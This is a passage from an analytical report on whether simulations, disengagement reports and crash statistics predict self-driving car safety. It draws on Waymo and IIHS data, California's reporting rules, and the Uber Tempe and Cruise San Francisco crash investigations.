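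The rise in minor contacts probably has more to do with where and how the cars drove. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) described the first million driverless miles, which were driven in parts of California as well as Arizona. Waymo (2023) listed crowds, double-parked cars and construction zones among the conditions. Of the 20 contacts, 11 happened while the Waymo car was stationary and 8 involved parking. Nine caused no damage, nobody reported an injury, and only two resembled police-reported crashes in which a vehicle has to be towed.

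A driverless taxi has to stop, wait and park by itself, whereas in 2019 a safety driver may sometimes have taken over these tasks. The simulator may also have missed some minor contacts, because an error of a few centimetres can turn a scrape into a near miss. Neither explanation would affect airbag crashes much, so the two rates could easily move in opposite directions.

The comparison is also slightly less certain because the definitions differ. Both contact counts included very minor events, but Waymo inferred airbag deployment in the simulated crashes, while the later record uses actual deployments. The later record excludes crashes in which a vehicle hit a Waymo car in a valid parking space.

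A clean test would have required Waymo to publish a forecast for one software version in one area, remove the safety drivers and then count crashes by the same definition. The 65,000 driverless miles in the 2020 study come closest to this. At the airbag-crash rate from the miles with safety drivers, about 0.07 such crashes would be expected in those driverless miles. There was one, when another car hit a slowing Waymo from behind. The chance of at least one was about 7%. This is at most mild evidence that the estimate was too low, and it is unreliable because Schwall and colleagues extended the driverless period to September 2020 specifically to include this crash.

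The paper presented its counts as a snapshot of 2019 performance rather than a forecast, and warned that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

### Fatal crashes with the driver replaced

Waymo cites *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, as evidence about deaths. The study began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed most of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results or why. Waymo then selected 72 crashes on suitable mapped roads in which its software could replace the driver of a car or other light vehicle.

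The software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the conflict in 52 simulations, and the driver who had to respond in 39. Many crashes were simulated once with each driver replaced.

Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the starting point of each simulation so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Without this adjustment, replacing the driver with the software would often have removed the conflict by accident. For example, if the original driver had been speeding, a car that kept to the limit would have reached the junction later and missed the other vehicle. Each run began before the other vehicle came within sensor range, and that vehicle never tried to avoid the crash. They ran each case five times with software from February 2021 and used the worst result.

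| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responded to it | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four less severe crashes, another driver turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the software reduced the impact speed by 19% to 66%. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one of these crashes and from 48% to 37% in another.

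The perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the human drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or pulled out in front of traffic, and software that follows the rules would not repeat those mistakes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that it might make different ones. A collection of human crashes cannot show how often it would.

The 82% in the second row is a better measure of driving skill, but it comes from only 39 cases. If those were a random sample of similar crashes, the true share could be from about 66% to 92%. Most of the simulations left out surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the car's view, and the simulated sensors performed at their average level. Some intersection crashes were so close that a small change in speed or timing could have reversed the outcome.

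Nobody can yet compare these results with fatal crashes on the road because there is no separate fatal crash rate for Waymo. Waymo's injury crashes, however, show a similar pattern by crash type. The next table, again calculated for this report, combines both roles in the simulations and compares them with injury crashes over all driverless miles through June 2026.

| Crash type | Fatal crashes avoided in simulation | Injury crashes expected at the human benchmark | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference |
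|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | −97% |

Front-to-rear crashes show the weakest results in both the simulations and the road record. The percentages are similar partly by chance, because the simulations included only five front-to-rear crashes and four crashes with cyclists. Fatal crashes may also differ from those that cause minor injuries.

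Most of this pattern was predictable without a simulator. A car can avoid running a red light, but it can do little about a driver who hits it from behind while it waits at one. The agreement with the road record makes a serious error in the simulations less likely, but it would be stronger evidence if the simulations had predicted something surprising.

### A sober driver watching the road

Police reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so outperforming them is a low standard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues replaced them with a more demanding comparison, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), the kind of model driver that Waymo uses in its collision avoidance tests.

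The comparison covered 16 of the 39 responding cases. In 20 others, Waymo's software had avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, and in the remaining three, another vehicle had hit Waymo's from behind. In each of the 16, the model took over from Waymo's software when the emergency began. It used real crashes and near misses to estimate when an attentive person would react, then braked and in some runs also swerved. Its deceleration increased at 30 metres per second cubed to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared.

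Small differences in reaction time matter a great deal in such cases. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when another vehicle blocks the road 35 metres ahead. With this braking, a driver who reacts after 0.4 seconds stops just in time, but one who reacts half a second later hits the vehicle at almost 13 metres per second (29 miles per hour).

Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes (75%) and the model avoided 10 (62.5%). The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. The software did better mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six crashes the model did not avoid, it had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

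The difference in crashes avoided comes from two cases. If the software and the model were equally good, both cases would still favour the software one time in four. The software's advantage is more convincing because it also had a lower injury risk in the other four crashes that the model did not avoid.

The model of a good human driver took over only once a conflict had begun, so it started with the speed and position Waymo's software had chosen and benefited from any earlier caution. The test therefore does not compare Waymo with a good human driver over a whole journey.

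An error in the simulated sensors could also favour Waymo. If the sensors detected a turning car too early, Waymo's software would react too early, but the model would not, because its reaction time came from human data. Scanlon and colleagues partly guarded against this by assuming the software computed unusually slowly.

Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so road data cannot test the comparison with NIEON. The benchmark for Waymo's crash record is all human drivers.

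### What happened on the road

Waymo builds its human benchmarks from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The figures below cover 271.3 million driverless miles and count crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
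|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The serious-injury result is a 95% reduction, based on about three crashes where human drivers would be expected to have 58. Assuming the benchmark is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because there were so few crashes, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

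A good safety record does not show that the earlier simulations were accurate. Waymo also tested its cars on roads and closed courses, expanded gradually and changed its software throughout. Those measures could have made the service safe even if the simulator was inaccurate.

Waymo calculated these results itself, but IIHS researchers provided an outside check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles, and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. It reports that Waymo's own earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), had found 55% fewer over 7.14 million miles.

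Human drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, whereas companies had to tell the federal regulator about almost any contact. To make the two sets of reports comparable, the IIHS team read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. If two of the three researchers did not agree, all three discussed the case. Of the 736 crashes from all companies, they kept 159, including 64 from Waymo's driverless cars.

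| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Two crashes in 555,000 miles are too few to show much about Waymo's safety in Austin. They are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo could have been much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own figures, had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

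The most obvious objection to the study is that its crash count depends on judgement. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes that met the study's other criteria, but the researchers excluded 308 of them as too minor, leaving 64 (17%). They would have had to count about 203 (55%) for Waymo's rate to match the human rate.

A check in the study suggests the error is smaller than that. Across all companies, 16% of the excluded crashes had some record of police involvement. Adding that share of Waymo's excluded crashes would raise its total from 64 to about 113, which would still put its crash rate 44% below the human rate. Many of the crashes the researchers counted had no recorded police involvement, so the original total may even be too high.

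The human mileage data also has a problem in Phoenix, where recorded mileage fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, although the number of crashes hardly changed. This raised the human crash rate from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting, but found it made little difference to their conclusions. Waymo's rate in Phoenix was 76% below even the lower 2023 human rate.

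Another objection is that the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. This helps explain why its rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate in the study. Empty cars do not affect the total number of crashes, and Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the city. The study's human rate for injury crashes is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo raises its figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The same adjustment would raise the IIHS figure to only 1.87, leaving Waymo's benchmark 3.6 times as high. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjusted IIHS figures almost match Waymo's.

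Most of the remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes from Waymo adjusting its benchmark for the dense streets where its cars drive. The adjustment is sensible, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on it. Waymo's injury rate in the city through June 2026 was 0.67 per million miles, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 64% below the adjusted IIHS rate.

The IIHS study also supports one pattern in the fatal-crash reconstructions. In those simulations, the software avoided both crashes in which the driver it replaced had hit someone from behind, but none of the three in which another vehicle struck the Waymo. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, but the interval extends from 65% less often to 3% more often.

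### Other companies

According to IIHS, Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but the other companies in the federal data do not. IIHS therefore could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, Zoox or the others, so there are no public crash rates from real roads to compare with any simulated estimates from those companies.

Crash counts can't be compared with human crash rates unless the mileage is also known. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, including 32 in San Francisco. If Cruise had driven about 13 million driverless miles there, its crash rate would have equalled the rate they used for human drivers in the area, and if it had driven half as far, its rate would have been twice as high.

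Teoh and colleagues judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main cause of 22% of its driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. These shares don't account for miles driven, so a company with a higher share could still crash less often per mile. The researchers want regulators to require monthly mileage reports for each location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving.

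## Whether disengagement rates say anything about crashes

Few companies have published the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, but every company testing in California had to report how often a safety driver or the system switched off automated driving. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), a law firm article, observes that people often treated these disengagement reports as the only source of information on self-driving cars. If software with fewer disengagements also crashed less, the reports would offer an early and cheap way to check a simulator's scores.

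### What California counted

California created the reporting rule in 2014 and amended it in 2018, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). Once a year, each company with a testing permit had to report its disengagements, meaning every time automated driving ended because the technology had failed or because the safety driver needed to take control to stay safe. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), each report listed the vehicles, the date, place and cause of each disengagement, and each vehicle's monthly mileage. Drivers took over either in response to a warning from the system or on their own initiative.

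The rule left a lot to judgement. Suppose a safety driver brakes because the car is approaching a double-parked lorry rather fast. One company might report this because the driver felt unsafe, while another might decide that the car would have stopped anyway and leave it out. A company that tells its drivers to take over near every school will also have more disengagements than one that tells them to wait for clear signs of danger.

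The state did not provide a list of causes, so companies described them in their own words. Fenwick found that Toyota's research institute described almost all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement". Several companies wrote "perception discrepancy", which could mean anything from a precaution to a very dangerous fault. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), which reviews earlier studies, reports that people initiated 25% of the disengagements in one sample. It also attributes more than half of disengagements to system problems, including perception and planning. Researchers had to devise their own categories to calculate such figures.

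### A lower rate from easier roads

The reports also did not record what types of road the cars drove on, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. A company could therefore improve its rate by driving on easier roads, without improving its software.

Suppose a company's cars have 1 disengagement per 1,000 miles in the city centre and 0.2 in the suburbs. Without a safety driver, they would have 5 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. The company drives 100,000 miles a year and moves most of its testing to the suburbs in the second year.

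| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in the city centre | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| Miles in the suburbs | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Disengagements | 75 + 5 = 80 | 25 + 15 = 40 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Driverless crashes per million miles, city centre | 5 | 5 |
| Driverless crashes per million miles, suburbs | 2 | 2 |

The disengagement rate has halved, but a driverless service in the city centre would be exactly as dangerous as before.

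A company can also look worse than it is. Fenwick quotes the journalist Jack Stewart, who describes a company that tests a new and faulty software version near its California headquarters while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona, where it does not have to file disengagement reports. In the 2025 figures, Zoox went about three times as far between disengagements as Waymo. That gap is too large to be chance, but it could come from differences in the roads, the drivers' instructions or the software under test.

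### Takeovers that would have ended without contact

In Waymo's simulations of what would have happened without a takeover, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. Schwall and colleagues counted every event in which automated driving ended, a broader definition than California's, and they say only a tiny fraction were related to safety.

The difference between the definitions is large. If the 29 disengagements that led to simulated contact were less than 0.1% of the total, there must have been more than 29,000 in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 210 miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* puts the lowest rate that any manufacturer reported in California in 2019 at 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo's Arizona cars would have had about 460 disengagements.

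If all 29 simulated contacts were among those 460, about 6% of the reportable disengagements would have led to contact. The comparison is rough because the roads were different, but it shows that the 99.9% figure cannot be applied to the events companies reported to California.

A count dominated by routine events also gives poor warning of danger. If new software doubled the number of disengagements that would have led to contact, from 29 to 58, the total across all disengagements would rise by only about 0.1%. An analyst would notice the change only by examining the dangerous events separately.

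### Crashes in the California data

One early study of the California reports found an average of one accident per 178 disengagements, according to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). It also found a strong correlation between miles driven in automated mode and the number of accidents.

Neither result shows that a company with a lower disengagement rate is safer. The first shows only that disengagements are much more common than accidents. We would expect the second even if every company were equally safe, because cars that drive further have more opportunities to crash. They also have more opportunities to disengage, which can make disengagements and crashes appear related, as in this invented example.

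| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Crashes | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Crashes per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 500,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 2,000,000 | 800 | 20 | 0.4 | 1 |

Companies with more disengagements have more crashes, but only because they drive more miles. All three companies have the same crash rate, although Company A's disengagement rate is two and a half times Company B's. A useful study would have to compare rates per mile on similar roads.

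*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a study of individual events that examined which factors make a disengagement without a crash more likely. Such work can help engineers decide which takeovers to investigate first, but it does not rank companies by safety.

The types of crash also weaken the link between disengagements and crashes. The survey reports that rear-end collisions were the most common type, and that one study identified a typical pattern in which the automated car stops suddenly and the vehicle behind hits it. Such a crash can happen without a disengagement, since the system may stay in control throughout and the safety driver can do little about the vehicle behind.

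### How a safety driver breaks the link

During testing, the safety driver's job is to prevent the crashes that disengagements might otherwise predict, so a careful driver raises the number of disengagements and lowers the number of crashes. Suppose two companies use identical software that would crash 10 times per million miles without a safety driver. Over that distance, the first company's drivers prevent 90% of these crashes and also take over 40 times when there is no danger. The second company's more cautious drivers prevent 99% of the crashes and take over unnecessarily 400 times.

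| Per million miles | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 9 | 9.9 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 40 | 400 |
| Total disengagements | 49 | about 410 |
| Crashes during testing | 1 | 0.1 |
| Crashes without a safety driver | 10 | 10 |

During testing, the second company has more than eight times as many disengagements as the first but a tenth as many crashes. Once the safety drivers leave, both companies have the same crash rate.

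Drivers' trust in the system also affects how often they disengage it. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites research in which disengagements by the system became less common but those by drivers remained frequent, and attributes this to a continued lack of trust. If drivers come to trust the system, the rate could fall without any change to the software. It could also fall because drivers have become less attentive, which would make testing more dangerous.

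Some faults leave the driver too little time to take over. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* cites studies in which drivers took control an average of 0.60 to 1.13 seconds after a warning. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 8 to 15 metres in that time. A fault that appears within that distance of an obstacle may cause a crash even if the driver responds normally.

The most direct test of whether disengagements predict crashes would compare a software version's disengagement rate with its crash rate once it runs without safety drivers. Outsiders cannot do this even for Waymo, because its published driverless record combines many versions.

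### Comparing simulator scores with disengagements

A developer could check its simulator by recording a score for each new software version, then counting each version's disengagements on the same roads with the same instructions to drivers. If the simulator ranked the versions correctly, those with better scores should need fewer safety-related takeovers. Outsiders could not make this comparison from the California reports alone, because the state did not require companies to include simulator scores or software versions.

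The distance needed to compare two versions by their disengagement rates depends on what counts as a disengagement. At Waymo's 2025 California rate of one per 19,234 miles, each version would have to drive about 6.8 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Waymo drove about half that distance in its California tests that year. Under the broad definition in its 2020 study, about 75,000 miles would be enough, but most of the events would be routine. Developers could exclude many of these by counting only takeovers that meet a fixed danger threshold, such as coming within a second of a collision.

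The simulator scenarios would also have to be new to the engineers. Schwall and colleagues report that Waymo adds disengagements to a library of scenarios for testing future software. A better score on that library may therefore show only that engineers have fixed old faults.

Simulators may have influenced the disengagement counts. In 2025, the California DMV proposed that companies report disengagements they had judged unnecessary after simulating them. If a company had previously left these events out, an overoptimistic simulator would have both lowered its disengagement rate and raised its simulator score, so the two figures would agree because they contained the same error.

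### A flawed public number or none

The companies had objected to the reports for years. Fenwick quotes one chief executive who called them "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a vehicle was ready for commercial use. Waymo said they gave no relevant insight into its technology and did not distinguish it from its competitors.

A more serious objection was that the rule could discourage useful tests. A company that took its cars to difficult junctions would learn more but look worse than one that stayed on quiet roads. Fenwick also argued that the emphasis on road miles discouraged simulation, and quoted one chief executive's estimate that a simulated mile could be as informative as 1,000 road miles. That estimate is open to Koopman's objection that simulation cannot reveal hazards that nobody thought to include in it.

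Supporters of the reports could argue that little else was public. Almost no other state required companies to report on their tests, and Fenwick called the result an "information desert". Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, described the dispute as a reminder of how little there was to measure progress. Fenwick urged the companies to publish simulation data and explain the context of their road miles.

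Better definitions were another possible remedy, and in an earlier rulemaking a commenter asked the California DMV to make disengagement and crash reports more specific and consistent. San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA (2025), wanted to keep disengagement rates among the minimum safety measures, alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and stranded vehicles. This was reasonable because the other measures could reveal when a company had lowered its disengagements by telling drivers to intervene less.

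### What California put in its place

The state first planned to improve the reports. Its April 2025 proposal would have made them monthly, introduced standard categories and covered every disengagement except those expected in a planned test or at the geographic edge of the operating domain. Companies objected that this would produce many reports of routine events. In December the state changed its plan, and California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supported replacing disengagements with a narrower measure. The final rules were approved on April 28, 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

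Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing with safety drivers must report each takeover in response to a system failure, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The monthly reports give the time, coordinates and cause of each takeover, with standard categories for causes such as software, hardware, weather and other road users. The requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect.

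The new measure should remove many routine events, but it still depends on the company's judgement. Suppose a safety driver takes over because the car has not slowed for a cyclist. The company must report this if it calls it a software malfunction, but not if it decides that the system was working normally and the driver was being cautious. San Francisco's transport agency did not necessarily oppose the change but warned that the new term "appears to be entirely subjective" (SFMTA, 2025). It asked the state to publish the reporting templates so that others could check whether they solved this problem.

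The rules add other reporting requirements, including monthly mileage, hard braking and, for driverless tests, vehicles that become stranded. Hard braking is defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Unlike disengagements, it can be measured with or without a safety driver, so researchers could check whether a company's braking rate during supervised tests predicts its later driverless crashes. But hard braking can be a sign of either risky driving or a good response to someone else's mistake.

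The braking rule applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco has almost no such roads except freeways, so the state will probably receive few reports from the city, where most of California's automated driving has taken place. The agency wanted companies to report any hard braking for a pedestrian or cyclist, since collisions below 35 miles per hour can still kill. It also asked for mileage by county and large city, but the state did not adopt this. Without local mileage, a company could still improve its statewide rate by driving more on easier roads.

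## Whether the serious failures lay within what had been simulated

Crash and disengagement rates cannot show why a dangerous fault got past a developer's tests, but investigation reports sometimes can. Koopman's objection about unforeseen hazards implies that the worst failures should involve situations that developers had never simulated. But a fault can also reach the road when developers did simulate the situation. The simulated car may have handled it better than the real one would, engineers may have seen a bad result and released the software anyway, or the score may have ignored the kind of harm that followed.

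### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

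| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
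| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the positions it had already recorded and treated the woman as a new object with no known movement. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would follow its lane, as most do. Neither prediction put her in front of the car until the last second and a half. The design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software could have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

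The car was also slow to brake. Uber had limited the software to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could build up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency a second too late to stop in time.

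The software then waited another second, a delay that Uber called action suppression. During this time it checked whether the hazard was real, and the safety driver could take over, but the car gave no warning that the delay had begun. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

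The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour if the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the emergency, with the quicker build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash.

The safety driver had looked away from the road for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named this as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

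### What Uber's tests had covered

People at Uber knew that jaywalking was a hazard. The company used moving dummies to train its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met them while the car was driving itself. The fleet had covered the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, but the software still had no proper way of dealing with jaywalkers.

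It is less clear whether Uber had simulated such a crossing. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which describes the software in detail, mentions no simulation of one before the crash. Uber did have simulation engineers, including Matt Ranney, whose talk *Inside a Self-driving Uber* covered how the company tested new software before putting it in the fleet. But Engadget's *Uber reportedly increased self-driving simulations* (2018) repeated claims by The Information's sources that Uber had neglected simulation and that much of the code did not work with the driving software. Those sources saw no direct link between this and the woman's death.

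Uber's own audit after the crash suggests that the company had not always enforced the tests. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the audit recommended that Uber "consistently" require software to pass offline tests and a set of track tests before it went on the road.

The type of simulator would also have mattered. If Uber had used one that passes the software a list of correctly labelled objects, it would have labelled the woman as a pedestrian throughout. The software might then have predicted her path and stopped, and the test would have passed without revealing the fault that killed her. The simulator would have needed realistic lidar and radar data, or a recording of an earlier jaywalker, to expose that fault.

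After the crash, Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded. Uber had set that system to switch off whenever the automated driving system was on. Volvo ran 20 simulations, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that a standard safety feature could have prevented the death.

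Uber replayed the crash data through software from September 2018, which its engineers had changed to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for the possibility that a pedestrian was jaywalking. Uber reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The replay shows that the engineers had repaired this fault, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian, because they knew exactly which case it had to pass.

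Uber also said that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms. But its cars now drove at no more than 25 miles per hour, so this did not show that the change would work at the speed of the crash.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed against the signal in front of a driverless Cruise car, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car also hit her and ran over her with its front wheel. It stopped for a fraction of a second, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

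Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their timelines and found several missed opportunities before the Cruise car reached the pedestrian. While she was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. About 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, its predictions put her and the Nissan on a possible collision course, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users.

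The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had started braking then, even allowing for the delay before the brakes took effect. The software sent its braking command half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

Few human drivers could react within 0.78 seconds, so the Cruise car might have passed an attentive-driver test like Waymo's if the test had started when the pedestrian entered the car's lane. A test that started when the Nissan hit her, more than two seconds earlier, would have been harder to pass. Exponent thought that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation.

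The second mistake came after the impact. The software had tracked the woman only intermittently in the last moments. It therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact, according to the passage from Exponent's report in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian*. The car was supposed to clear the traffic lane after a side impact. It set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote assistant had connected.

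The car dragged her at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The left wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. The car stopped only because it detected a slipping wheel. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

### Simulation before and after the Cruise crash

Neither commissioned report establishes whether Cruise had simulated a person under the car or a pedestrian thrown from one lane into another. Both excluded safety engineering from their scope, as Koopman points out. Some Cruise staff told the law firm that it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". This suggests that they considered the situation too strange to design for, but Cruise may still have tested it.

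The crash would also have been hard to produce in many simulators. A rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model is designed to keep simulated road users from hitting anything. In log replay, road users hit each other only if they did so in the recording. A designer would have had to script the first collision and simulate how a human body moves after it.

Even a test that included both impacts might have missed the dragging, because some scores depend only on what happens up to the first contact. Under NeuroNCAP's formula, for example, an impact speed of 18.6 miles per hour and a reference speed of 19.1 would give the Cruise car 0.1 points out of 5, whether it then dragged the pedestrian or stayed still and waited for help.

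After the crash, Cruise (2023) told the federal regulator that it had spent about three weeks reviewing past driving and running extensive simulations of comparable situations to estimate how often the fault might cause harm. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise recalled the software, and NHTSA says the recall affected 950 vehicles.

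Cruise had driven a little over five million miles by then. If the fault caused such a collision once every 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in that distance was about 39%. If it caused one every 100 million miles, the chance was about 5%. The crash therefore fits the higher rate in Cruise's range better, although one event cannot rule out the lower rate.

Once in 10 million miles is about half the rate at which human drivers have serious-injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark, so a car with a few such faults could be more dangerous than a human driver. The comparison is rough because Cruise counted collisions with a risk of serious injury, while the benchmark counts actual injuries.

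### The incomplete account and the loss of the permit

Cruise met officials on October 3, the day after the crash. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, including some of those who briefed officials. Staff did not mention the dragging because Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. News organisations received a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

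The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24 and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel's review, which Cruise paid for, found no proof that the company had set out to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The review drew on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors, but the firm interviewed none of the officials.

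The suspension therefore reflects more than how badly the car drove. The DMV also called the cars unsafe, according to Newsio's *Cruise robotaxis in crisis* (2023), but it might have decided differently if Cruise had given a full account on the first day. A simulator score could not have forecast how Cruise's managers would behave.

### Cruise's cars and children

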